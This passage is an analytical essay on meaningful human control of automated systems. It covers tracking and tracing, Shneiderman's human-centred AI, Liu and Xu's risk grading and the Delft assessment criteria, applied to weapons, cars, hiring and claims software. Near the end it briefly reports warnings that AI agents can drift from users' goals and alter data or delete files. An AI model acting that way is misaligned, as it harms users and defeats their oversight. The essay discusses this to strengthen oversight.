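Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training. No individual meets both requirements, even though each is met by someone in the organisation, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see the same danger with partly automated cars, if a manufacturer knows the car's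 limits and uses the terms and conditions to pass responsibility to drivers who don't know them.

In other respects the condition is lenient. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, notes that the conditions need to hold only for some of the people involved. An engineer at headquarters could satisfy tracing even if no reviewer had the required understanding. The engineer also need only be "in the position to understand", and it is unclear how much that demands. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether a person must know the system's inner logic or only how it usually behaves, and says the theory is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different settings. This vagueness is reasonable for a general theory, but it lets an organisation choose whichever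 reading it already satisfies.

### Control without the operator, and control for bad ends

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, on their account, a system may be under meaningful human control even if it does not always respond to the person operating it. It may respond to designers, legislators or policymakers instead. A self-driving car should obey the traffic laws, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, even if its driver has unusual views about them. People can also gain control by changing the car's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be under control on a road where automated vehicles have their own lane.

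For weapons, this means that a human need not approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Mark Roorda's argument that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets, even if no human takes part in the attack itself. They agree that control can work at a distance but doubt that the procedures are enough, because requiring generals to make the necessary judgements does not make them able to do so. These judgements include how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could hack it and whether the staff could switch it off in time.

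Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. They say this would satisfy both tracking, because the weapon does what the commander wants, and tracing, because the commander is clearly to blame. They regard meaningful human control as necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

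This result makes sense if the purpose of control is to keep someone responsible. It is harder to reconcile with their definition of tracking, which concerns the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances". The laws of war are surely relevant to a commander planning an attack, and if the weapon has to track them, it fails the condition. It meets the condition only if the relevant reasons are the commander's own aims.

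### Good reasons or actual motives?

In 2022 Herman Veluwenkamp, who co-proposed the idea of a control gap, traced this problem to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what moves a person to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, whether or not it moves anyone. If you take an umbrella because you wrongly believe it will rain, you have a motivating reason but not a normative one.

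Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control does. An addict with an irresistible craving responds to a powerful motive but lacks control, because the addict cannot act on the good reasons for stopping.

This argument seems right, but it changes the verdict on the commander. A weapon that does not respond to the reasons against an unlawful attack does not track normative reasons, so it is not under meaningful human control. The commander is still to blame, but now only on the basis of tracing, because they understood the weapon and chose to use it.

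Kozlovski doubts that a system should track only normative reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. If he told it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, however, refusing would seem right.

A defender of Veluwenkamp can answer that there is a normative reason for the car to obey in the casino case. Adults are generally entitled to decide where they go, even badly, but not to destroy other people's flower beds. Designers could also settle such questions in advance through a moral operational design domain, the stated set of situations in which a system can work and ought to be used. Kozlovski suggests that they could use it to keep the car off lawns except in emergencies and to stop it from assessing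 a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.

Veluwenkamp raises a harder problem. For a utilitarian, the fact that braking would save a life gives the driver, the designer, the regulator and a passer-by the same reason to want the car to brake. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. A car that brakes for this reason is tracking everybody's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hoped that identifying whose reasons a system tracks would help to determine who controls it, but agent-neutral reasons do not identify any particular person.

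Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that reasons reach a system through people's roles. Their example is the head of a research group who uses an AI agent to manage her correspondence. She has a reason to keep manuscripts confidential because her institution requires it, and a reason to make time for students because she supervises them. Perhaps everyone has some reason to care about confidentiality, but that reason enters this agent's instructions through her position, so the agent is tracking her reasons.

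Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases where somebody already occupies such a role. The limitation is significant because people worry most about organisations that have divided the work so finely that nobody seems to be in charge. Veluwenkamp prefers a simpler solution: stop using tracking to decide who is responsible. Tracking would then determine only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing would identify the responsible person. This seems the better reply because it works whether or not reasons are agent-neutral, and it gives up little, since tracing was always meant to identify a responsible person.

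### Whose reasons?

Designers still have to decide whose reasons to build into a system. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest arranging reasons on a "proximity scale" by how closely they influence the system's behavior. Simple intentions for the present moment, such as to brake or steer right, are at the near end. Plans, such as to get home safely, are further away, and a society's norms and values are further still. Drivers usually supply the proximal (near) reasons, while governments supply some of the most distal (distant) ones through the law. Several people or institutions can therefore control the same car at once.

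A reason's proximity depends partly on time and partly on complexity, and only the order of reasons on the scale matters. A vehicle on Mars may respond about 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer it away from a crater, but the intention to steer is still the nearest reason.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. The car did respond to the driver's proximal intentions, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely, because it did not detect the lorry and had no way of protecting him once he stopped paying attention. They suggest that a better design might have slowed the car gradually and stopped it in the emergency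 lane when he failed to react.

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, can fail in the same way even when no single action is bad. Baum and colleagues imagine that the researcher's agent declines several meetings over a week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already booked. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent turns them away more often than journalists or collaborators, and the researcher would object if she saw the pattern. Approving every message herself would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Baum and colleagues recommend that she state her purposes, limits and priorities beforehand, say when the agent must hand a decision back to her, and revise these instructions after inspecting what it has done.

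Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer, as an illustration, a simple rule for handling conflicting reasons. The system should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Kozlovski retells their example of Lucy, who wants to drive her automated car herself. The car lets her, but it takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, because her wish to drive now conflicts with her more distal wish to be safe.

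Taken literally, the rule gives strange results. If Lucy brakes for a child and braking will make her late for work, her intention to brake conflicts with her more distal plan to be punctual. The rule then implies that the car should ignore the brake, which it should not do. One could repair the rule by saying that the plan to be punctual is itself overridden by a still more distal norm against killing people, but this works only because somebody has put the right norms at the distal end of the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. Their scale lays out the candidates well, but people have to choose between them on other grounds.

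### When reasons do not settle the choice

Any such rule assumes that reasons can be put in order. Kozlovski argues that often they cannot, and uses the term "reasons underdetermination" for cases where the reasons make neither option better but do not make the two equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better for that person, but the two are hardly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, and it might well not.

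More information would not necessarily help, because the problem is not ignorance. People can still sometimes compare such things. There is no unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Kozlovski takes tracking to mean that a system identifies the relevant reasons, weighs them and acts on the balance. If the reasons have no definite balance, the system has nothing to act on. Limiting the system to normative reasons does not help, because good reasons often fail to settle a choice. Restricting the situations in which it operates does not help either, since hard choices can arise in any of them. Giving every reason a numerical score for proximity would produce an answer, but it would assume a unit of measurement that may not exist.

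Kozlovski illustrates this with a mutiny. Soldiers rebel because of unpaid wages or bad conditions, and their commander has to respond. Past commanders have negotiated, punished soldiers harshly and even executed them. The right response depends on what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing. It also involves trade-offs between justice and expedience and between deterrence and reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to have a program assign a weight to each factor and calculate the best response.

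The best reply is that tracking requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, which it can do even when there is no single best answer. A program that advises the commander to negotiate can track reasons if it would withdraw the advice once negotiation became indefensible, for example because the mutineers had started killing prisoners, and if it would never recommend executing men who had only complained about their pay. It does not have to prove that negotiation was better than every other reasonable response. We do not expect that of the commander, who is plainly in control when choosing among reasonable responses.

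Still, the reply does not fully resolve the difficulty, because a commander deals with one mutiny, while a program may make thousands of similar choices. If those choices all lean the same way, the program would be carrying out a policy that nobody had adopted.

Kozlovski mentions several possible remedies and leaves their development to future research. The system could detect such cases and pass them to a person, although this would make it much less useful if they were common. Designers could use "precisification", choosing one exact version of a vague standard. Or people could follow the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. This fits well with the approach of Baum and colleagues, who expect reasonable people to write different instructions for the same kind of agent and therefore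 want the instructions to be open to challenge and revision. For recurring choices, an organisation could commit publicly and in advance, which would give its software something definite to track.

### Herbert and the hiring system

Kozlovski's objection to tracing starts with an imaginary executive called Herbert, who has the final say over hiring at his company. He interviews the candidates, offers a job to Abigail and rejects April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds Herbert responsible for discrimination. The panel could mean three different things by this.

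In a second version of the story, which Kozlovski takes from earlier work by Baum and others, Herbert follows a software system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, so he has good reason to think it is fair. It does not explain its recommendations.

| Sense of "responsible" | What the panel would mean | What changes when Herbert follows the system |
|---|---|---|
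| Accountability | Herbert deserves blame | He did not know that he was discriminating and had good reason to think he was not |
| Answerability | Herbert can explain or justify the rejection | He can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it rejected April |
| Attributability | The rejection expresses Herbert's own values | The bias did not come from anything he valued |

Herbert has the same authority in both versions, but in the second he is not directly responsible in any of these senses. A common remedy is to make the system display the reasons for its output. If Herbert could see that it had marked April down because of her ethnicity, he could overrule it, and he would deserve blame if he did not.

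Kozlovski argues that reasons are not enough. A system may use thousands of variables that each make a tiny difference, so any short list of reasons could mislead. Reasons can also underdetermine a decision. Suppose a meal planner recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear, with the explanation that bananas are creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but pears are sweet, and the explanation does not show why creaminess should matter more than sweetness.

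The same gap matters much more if a system recommends giving an organ to patient A and not to patient B. Its explanation may cite A's age or general health, but other factors favour B, and by assumption neither patient has the stronger case overall. Kozlovski thinks the explanation may be good enough for accountability, because the doctor can at least check that the system did not rely on a bad reason. It is not enough for answerability, since she cannot tell B's family why A came first. Attributability also suffers, because a doctor who sees that either choice would be reasonable has little motive to challenge the recommendation and may end up approving value judgements that she never made.

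Part of the answer is that Kozlovski expects more from the doctor than we expect from people who decide without a machine. Someone who chose law over the clarinet can say what attracted them to law but may not be able to say why it outweighed music. We still think they can answer for their career. The doctor could truthfully tell B's family that the medical reasons allowed either choice and that in such cases the hospital gives priority to whoever has waited longest. The family could then ask the hospital to defend its rule, and the people who adopted it would be answerable for it. This works only if the hospital has such a rule and the doctor knows when the system is applying it.

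The tracing condition can also be met by someone other than Herbert. His position resembles the pilot's. He had a duty to check the system before relying on it, and by trusting its accreditation he may have done as much as he reasonably could. If so, responsibility traces back to the system's builders and accreditors. They could have tested it by changing only the candidate's ethnicity on an application, the same kind of test that would have revealed the reliance on snow in the wolf photographs. If they were able to run that test and knew that others would hold them responsible for the results, the tracing condition is met even though they never ran it, and April has someone to blame. If the supplier had kept the system closed to the accreditors and its own engineers thought that fairness was the customer's concern, April would face the same responsibility gap as the one between the programmers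 and the commanders.

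## Human-centred AI principles for combining automation with control

Human-centred AI is a design approach that aims to increase human ability and keep people in control while using high levels of automation. It includes advice on what to show on the screen, which actions to leave to the user and what records to keep, none of which the tracking and tracing conditions specify. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, who founded the human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland.

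### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts how much the computer does and how much control people have on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. The two axes replace the single scale of automation, on which every task given to the computer counts as control taken from the person. Shneiderman admits that his own textbook taught the single-scale view.

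His examples include the mobile phone camera. The phone sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the screen shows the picture the user will get. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct the focus.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano, baking | Lift, digital camera |
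| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high automation and high control "often, but not always". An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so full computer control is right. Because failure would be so harmful and nobody can step in, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once the device is in wide use. Full human control is right for playing the piano, because people do it for the satisfaction of mastering it.

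He also shows how one product, a device that gives patients morphine after surgery, could occupy any of the four positions. A simple drip bag delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, with little automation and no control for the patient. A more automated machine could vary the dose using the time of day and data from body sensors. A third design lets patients squeeze a trigger when they want more, but blocks another dose, typically for six to ten minutes, and caps the total over a few hours.

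His preferred design keeps the trigger and the overdose protection, but uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose size. It also explains the limits to patients. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of these devices, deal with power failures and study the records to improve the next model.

The trigger stays because the sensors cannot measure how much pain a patient feels. This is a better reason for human control than a general preference for it. Designers of other systems could also look for a fact that matters to the decision and that only a person can supply.

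### Too much of either

Shneiderman marks the far edges of his diagram as danger zones. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down to prevent a stall. The designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and nobody taught pilots how to switch to manual control. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, as the robotics researcher Angelique Taylor recounts in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), a review of Shneiderman's later book.

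"Excessive" is slightly misleading in this case. The software did one narrow job, far less than an ordinary autopilot does. The aircraft was dangerous because the pilots did not know about the software or how to overrule it, which is more a failure of control than a case of too much automation.

Too much human control can also kill, as when a car lets a drunk driver start the engine. Shneiderman recommends interlocks, devices that block an action when it would be dangerous. A breath test can keep the ignition off, and a jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. He thinks we should treat deadly "human mistakes" as design failures.

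An interlock takes an option away from the user, but usually one the user has no good reason to want, such as reverse thrust when a plane is in mid-air. An interlock is harder to defend when someone might need the blocked action, as a doctor may well need to prescribe an unusual drug.

Later accounts of Shneiderman's framework tend not to distinguish the danger zones from the quadrants beside them. Shneiderman places airbags and pacemakers in the quadrant of high automation and low human control, and he does not consider low human control a problem in these devices. However, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies the term "over-automation" to the whole quadrant, and Liu and Xu claim that the framework classifies it as problematic.

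### Principles for the interface

To help designers reach high levels of both, Shneiderman offers six rules that he calls the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire. His own examples of ordinary machines show what each one means:

- "consistent interfaces to allow users to form, express, and revise intent": a cook can change an oven's setting partway through to brown a chicken.
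- "continuous visual display of the objects and actions of interest": the camera's screen shows the picture before the user takes it.
- "rapid, incremental, and reversible actions": the user can zoom in a little, look, and zoom out again.
- "informative feedback to acknowledge each user action": a lift button lights up when someone presses it.
- "progress indicators to show status": a display shows which floor the lift has reached.
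- "completion reports to confirm accomplishment": a tone sounds when the lift arrives.

These rules suit a person who starts an action and waits for the result, but need some interpretation for a reviewer who checks a machine's proposals. For an insurer's doctor, the objects of interest would surely include the patient's record, so a screen that listed only the claims awaiting a signature would break the second rule, even if its layout were clear. Reversibility is also harder to provide, because the insurer can in principle reverse a denial, but only if somebody notices that it was wrong.

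### Tools, appliances and control centres

Shneiderman thinks designers go wrong when they imagine a computer as a teammate or partner. Shneiderman (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, the slides for a talk, suggests four other models:

- A supertool extends what its user can do. Spelling correction is one, and so is the Bloomberg terminal, a data system for financial professionals.
- An active appliance takes a setting and finishes the job by itself, like a dishwasher. He puts the implanted pacemaker here too.
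- A tele-operated device carries out actions that a person directs from elsewhere. His examples are NASA's Mars rovers and the da Vinci surgical system, whose maker tells patients that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the surgery.
- A control centre gives its staff information-rich displays covering many machines or cases at once, as at Johns Hopkins University's hospital.

Control centres are the most relevant to systems that act faster than people can approve each step. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* quotes Shneiderman as writing that when "rapid response necessitates autonomous activity", great care and constant review of performance will make that activity safer. The staff of a control centre are therefore on the loop, reviewing performance instead of approving each step.

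Taylor disagrees with Shneiderman's view that computers are only tools. She argues that some jobs need a robot with a body because it can do things that people physically cannot, and she cites the da Vinci system, which can work through smaller incisions. This is a weak counterexample, since Shneiderman uses the same system as a model of what he wants. They differ more over whether a machine could ever be a teammate. One clear advantage of Shneiderman's wording is that nobody will expect a tool to share the blame.

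### Governance outside the interface

An interface gives control to its current user, but some problems appear only across thousands of cases, and some users do not want to report them. Shneiderman (2022) therefore adds four levels of governance in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about his book.

The first is engineering practice within the team that builds the system. The 2021 slides list audit trails, established software workflows, testing to verify and validate the system, tests for bias, and explainable interfaces. Shneiderman wants a "flight data recorder for every robot", so that investigators can study near misses as well as disasters. He also wants explanation to start before a decision. For example, he would prefer that a bank give mortgage applicants an interactive display to explore in advance, rather than send rejected applicants a report on what went wrong.

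The next level is a safety culture in the organisation. Managers commit to safety, invite staff to report problems, have internal boards review failures, and publish reports on them. Independent bodies outside the organisation check its work. These include auditors, professional associations, product certifiers, and insurers that compensate people for failures.

Government regulation is the last level. Shneiderman counted regulators among the independent bodies in 2020, but the 2022 page lists them separately, with the perhaps optimistic claim that regulation can accelerate innovation. A published response to one of his essays, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Maintaining Control Over AI* (2021), gives an older example of the kind of rule that might help. When the United States Congress first authorised electronic surveillance in criminal investigations, it also required detailed annual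 reports on how well the surveillance worked. Fifty years later, the reports were still useful to Congress and the public.

Much of the Cigna dispute concerns facts that a published audit trail could settle, such as how long each doctor spent on a claim and how often doctors refused to sign. For the trail to correct anything, someone with the authority to stop the batches has to read it. The company pays its own engineers and often its auditors, which gives it some influence over what they look for.

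Taylor's more practical objection is that human-centred AI needs software engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders to work together, and that building those relationships takes time. Many organisations lack the people, and private companies are often short of time. Shneiderman could reply that airlines commit similar staff and time because crashes are worse. An insurer has less reason to do so if its mistakes mainly harm patients, so voluntary governance is likely to be weakest in such cases.

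### Liu and Xu's grading by risk

Liu and Xu define meaningful human control as requiring that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, that they can intervene effectively, and that responsibility for the result can be traced to them. This requires more than a high position on Shneiderman's control axis, because someone who can switch off a machine may not understand it well enough to know when to do so.

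They also match the amount of human authority and oversight to the risk:

| Risk | Who decides | Kind of oversight | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The AI | Records that people can trace afterwards | Data entry, basic customer support |
| Moderate | The AI proposes and people supervise | Regular review | Shopping suggestions, content moderation |
| High | A person, with the AI only as support | Supervision in real time | Surgical robots, autonomous weapons |

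People must be able to exercise their authority at every level where they have it. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it and must then use the changed version. Under Liu and Xu's proposal, patients could see the diagnosis and request a human review, doctors could add clinical details or adjust the model's settings, and administrators could inspect the model's accuracy and any unusual cases.

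Liu and Xu give a British procedure for eye scans as a good example. Software sorts the scans into clearly normal, clearly abnormal and uncertain. A nurse quickly checks the normal ones. An eye specialist studies the original image of each of the others and records whether to accept the software's suggestion, and why. Liu and Xu say that this cut average waits from three weeks to two days and reduced misdiagnoses by 28%, but the figures deserve little weight because their only cited sources are a paper on decision support in primary care and the National Health Service's home page. Requiring a written reason is still sensible, because inventing one for a scan is harder than ticking a box.

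The risk table is wrong for some of Shneiderman's cases. An implanted defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm, is among the highest-risk devices, but if a person had to make the final decision each time, the patient would die while waiting. Content moderation has the opposite problem. Liu and Xu call it moderate risk, but removing an urgent health warning could do serious harm.

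The human role should therefore depend on how long people have to decide, how predictable the task is and whether anyone can undo a mistake, as well as on risk. Liu and Xu write that slowing an AI system to a pace that people can supervise may remove much of its value, and they leave this dilemma unresolved.

### Are the two dimensions independent?

The weak version of Shneiderman's central claim is that more automation need not mean less human control. One good example, such as the camera, is enough to prove this. The strong version is that designers could combine any level of automation with any level of control for any task. Shneiderman does not believe this, since he says that people have no time to control an airbag. But readers can easily take his slogan of high control and high automation to mean that good design will always deliver both.

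Speed limits how much control design can give people, but some decisions are made faster than they need to be. An airbag has to deploy before a person could approve it, but no physical constraint requires a doctor to sign off an insurance claim in a second or so. Shneiderman observes that in medicine, law and finance there may be time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or look into it further. When an organisation says that its reviewers cannot keep up, it may have hired too few of them.

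Designers can sometimes avoid the need for a quick human response. Liu and Xu describe how Waymo's driverless cars ask a remote operator for help when they meet a closed road or an accident. If the operator does not respond in time, the car parks somewhere safe. This gives the operator time to think, but it works because a parked car is usually safe. It would not work for a device such as a pacemaker, which cannot safely stop while it waits for a human.

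Opacity is a separate obstacle to control. Liu and Xu warn that tools for explaining a complex model can be hard to understand and can contradict one another, so an attempt to increase control may reduce it. People do not always need to understand how a machine works to control it. Few photographers know how autofocus works, but they can all see that a face is blurred and take the picture again. Opacity does most damage when people also cannot see whether the decision was right, as when a parole board keeps someone in prison because of a risk score.

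Shneiderman says that people most need high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, and he places those tasks at "the research frontier". The successes he describes are mostly lifts, cameras, thermostats and household appliances, whose users know what they want, see the result quickly and can usually try again. High-stakes decisions about other people often lack all three features, so the examples do not show that his approach will work for such decisions.

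Placing a system on the diagram is also hard. Shneiderman lists anti-lock brakes among the devices that leave no time for human control, then includes them a few pages later among his examples of combining high control with high automation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the driver cannot control how the brakes pulse, but the pulsing helps the driver control the car. Taylor classes the da Vinci system as low in automation, although Shneiderman uses surgical robots to illustrate how automation can give people finer control. Shneiderman presents spelling correction as a supertool, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) ranks a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes.

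People will disagree about any new classification, but they disagree about this one for a more basic reason, which is that human control has no agreed unit of measurement. Shneiderman acknowledges this and calls for objective measures tied to particular tasks. Until those exist, the diagram can help a design team debate what users should be able to do, but a company's claim that its product belongs in the top right corner is weak evidence that it does.

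### Settings and outcomes

The anti-lock brakes also raise the question of what a person has to control. With many automated systems, people control only the settings and the machine controls what happens next, which can be enough. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees does not decide when the boiler fires, but the room reaches 20 degrees and the display shows it. The setting gives the user control over the outcome because its effect is predictable and the user can check the result.

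The link is much weaker in other systems. Liu and Xu give the example of an online shop whose software changes prices hourly in response to customers' behaviour. Managers who review it once a day can only accept what it has already done. They still control the settings, and could presumably switch the software off, but they cannot say what a customer will pay this afternoon. The settings might look the same even if the software learned to charge lonely people more for medicine.

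AI agents widen this gap, because a user gives an agent a goal and leaves it to choose the steps. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent's actions can drift away from the user's goal, and that a small mistake can spread quickly because the agent works across many systems at once. The agent may alter data or delete files as a result.

Shneiderman (2026) would rather drop the word "agent". In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list about a March conference talk, he blames the term for making computers seem human and so causing many misconceptions. He argues that only people have goals and intentions, and that AI is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Chirag Shah, a researcher on information seeking who had himself criticised the idea of human-AI collaboration, agreed with this description of machines but thought that "just a tool" might understate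 the practical stakes. Unlike a hammer, Shah said, AI systems change what their users believe they know and make it harder to see who is accountable, because people deploy them as if they had agency.

Shah's objection is right about the effects, and Shneiderman largely accepts the rest of Shah's analysis. Calling something a tool reminds people that a person must answer for its use, but does not give that person any more control. A company could call its claims software a tool in every document and still leave its doctors unable to judge a claim.

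Shneiderman proposes a control panel for chatbots. After the user types a request, the screen displays possible goals, styles, tones and formats, with buttons or sliders for changing them. He says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users do not know about. People find it easier to recognise an option than to remember that it exists, so a panel should help them say what they want and revise it. He believes the panel would also make users' responsibility for the result clearer.

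A panel like this would give users more control over a text's form but do less for its accuracy. A reader who has selected a reassuring tone and a short format still cannot tell from these settings whether a dose is correct. Shneiderman designed the proposal mainly for people looking for information, who can revise a request after seeing an answer. But an agent that spends hours on a task may have acted many times before its user sees anything. After the talk, Ryen White, who also studies search, told Shneiderman that control was especially interesting now that AI can take on long, complex tasks.

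Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, applies long-standing design advice to AI agents: give users an easy way to stop or undo an action. This means stop buttons, adjustable limits, and version control, which keeps earlier copies of a program that users can restore. Undoing works well for code, but it cannot recall an email that a patient has already read or give back weeks spent without treatment. An agent's designer would therefore do better to require approval before irreversible steps than at every step, because users would soon stop reading such frequent requests.

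### Which human is at the centre?

Human-centred AI is usually designed around the user. That works for the morphine trigger, because the patient who presses it is also the one in pain. In many high-stakes decisions, however, the user is not the person the decision affects. Bank staff use lending software, for example, but the result affects the applicant. A design could give the staff excellent control and the applicant none, and it would still rank high on human control in the diagram.

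Shneiderman does consider people in the applicant's position. His 2021 slides include rights, justice and dignity among the aims of human-centred AI, and his mortgage display is for applicants. But his vertical axis has only one value for "human control", so it cannot represent a conflict between two groups of humans.

Three editors of engineering journals responded with a similar criticism in *Maintaining Control Over AI*. They endorsed putting humans first but wanted to put "human values first" and to involve people beyond the immediate users. They drew up 26 commitments, with ten for designers, ten for regulators and six for other stakeholders. Designers promise to draw on people's lived experience, include everyone with a stake in the system and provide redress. Regulators must take account of people with little or no voice and must not help designers avoid accountability.

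The commitments cover the right people, but they are hard to enforce. An outsider could not check whether a designer has kept a promise of empathy and humility. The commitments can also conflict, because one gives users "ultimate control" while others protect the people whom users may harm. For example, a landlord using software to screen tenants might want the final say for reasons that the tenants would strongly object to. The list does not provide a rule for deciding whose control should give way.

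Liu and Xu's separate controls for patients, doctors and administrators are more concrete, and they show how unequal the shares of control can be. A patient who can request a human review has real power if the patient knows about the option and the reviewer sees more than the software did. An administrator cannot take the patient's place, but one who can examine the system's accuracy across all patients may notice an error that no individual patient could detect.

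Taylor would involve people earlier, while designers can still change the system. She works on hospital robots and interviews nurses and doctors about how a new machine would affect their workload. She wishes Shneiderman had said more about other methods, such as storyboards and design fiction, in which people work through imagined uses of a product before it exists. She interviews staff, but designers of a claims system would also need to speak to people whose claims an insurer had refused.

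Rating control separately for each group would be a simple fix for the framework. If the former employees are right, Cigna's managers would then rate high on control over the claims process, while its doctors and patients would rate low.

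## Criteria for judging whether control is meaningful

To rate how much control each group has, an assessor needs something to check. Tracking and tracing are hard to check directly, because nobody can open up a machine and see whether it responds to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore used the two conditions to work out four more practical properties. The team, based at Delft University of Technology, combined engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. The properties are roughly these:

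- People have stated the situations in which the system ought to work, and the system keeps to them.
- The people and the machine have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system completely lacking any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree. They set no minimum because how much is enough depends on the setting.

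### A hiring system that nobody can explain

A partly automated car and an imaginary hiring system illustrate the properties. In the hiring case, candidates record video answers to an employer's questions. Software scores the candidates by relating their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity, conscientiousness and willingness to learn. It learned these relationships from interviews with current employees and their annual performance evaluations.

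The employer sets a pass score, and the software lists the candidates who go through to the next round. Candidates never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of the scores. The employer has respectable motives. Screening used to take a lot of staff time, and the employer hopes the software will be less prejudiced than people and make the workforce more diverse.

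### The situations the system is for

The stated situations make up the system's moral operational design domain. The idea comes from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive itself and leave the rest to the driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also consider which uses are morally acceptable. A hammer, for example, can injure a person as well as drive in a nail, but normally only driving in the nail is acceptable.

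An assessor would ask to see the statement of the system's limits, find out whose reasons went into it, and check what stops the system from exceeding those limits. Some aircraft have software that blocks any command that would take the plane outside its operating limits. Moral limits are harder to build in because people disagree about them and cannot easily quantify them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundary to remain unclear, so they want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from it. People must also be free to decide that AI is unacceptable for the job.

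A system fails this criterion if nobody has defined its domain in writing or if nothing enforces that definition. Meeting the criterion supports both tracking and tracing, because a machine that stays within its domain responds better to people's reasons, and people who know the domain understand better what they are answerable for.

In the hiring case, the employer's reasons might include reducing discrimination and attracting more applicants, while candidates have an interest in deciding how to present themselves. The employer seems to have set no limit except the pass score. It should have considered, for example, candidates who stammer, because the software may be unable to infer conscientiousness from their voices. If the software cannot judge such candidates fairly, they fall outside its domain and a person should interview them. An assessor could ask how many candidates the employer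 has removed from the automated process for such reasons. If it has removed none, a written statement probably has little effect.

### What people and machine take the task to be

A driver may believe the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. People and machines therefore need compatible representations, meaning workable models of the task, the surroundings, and their respective roles and limits. Designers have to decide how detailed these should be. A car approaching a pedestrian may need to represent only the person's position and path, or also their age and intentions.

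An assessor would ask the people involved what they think the system measures, then compare their answers with what it actually measures. In the hiring case, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say the crucial idea is competence, because people disagree about what skills such as teamwork and creativity mean in a particular job. The employer thinks it is selecting creative and conscientious people, but the software has learned which expressions, words and tones go with good annual reviews among current staff.

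These could be very different, particularly if managers tended to give good reviews to people like themselves. A company that wanted a more diverse workforce would then have bought a tool for finding more of the same kind of people, and could not detect the mistake from the scores alone.

The system fails if a mismatch like this changes its decisions. The property mainly supports tracking, because a system that misrepresents competence cannot respond properly to the employer's reasons for wanting competent staff. An assessor could test for this much as they would test the program that confused wolves with snow, for instance by having an actor give the same answers in two accents.

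### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from a 2012 paper by Flemisch and others on cooperation between humans and machines. A person's ability to control a system should be at least as great as their authority over it, and their authority should be at least as great as their responsibility:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

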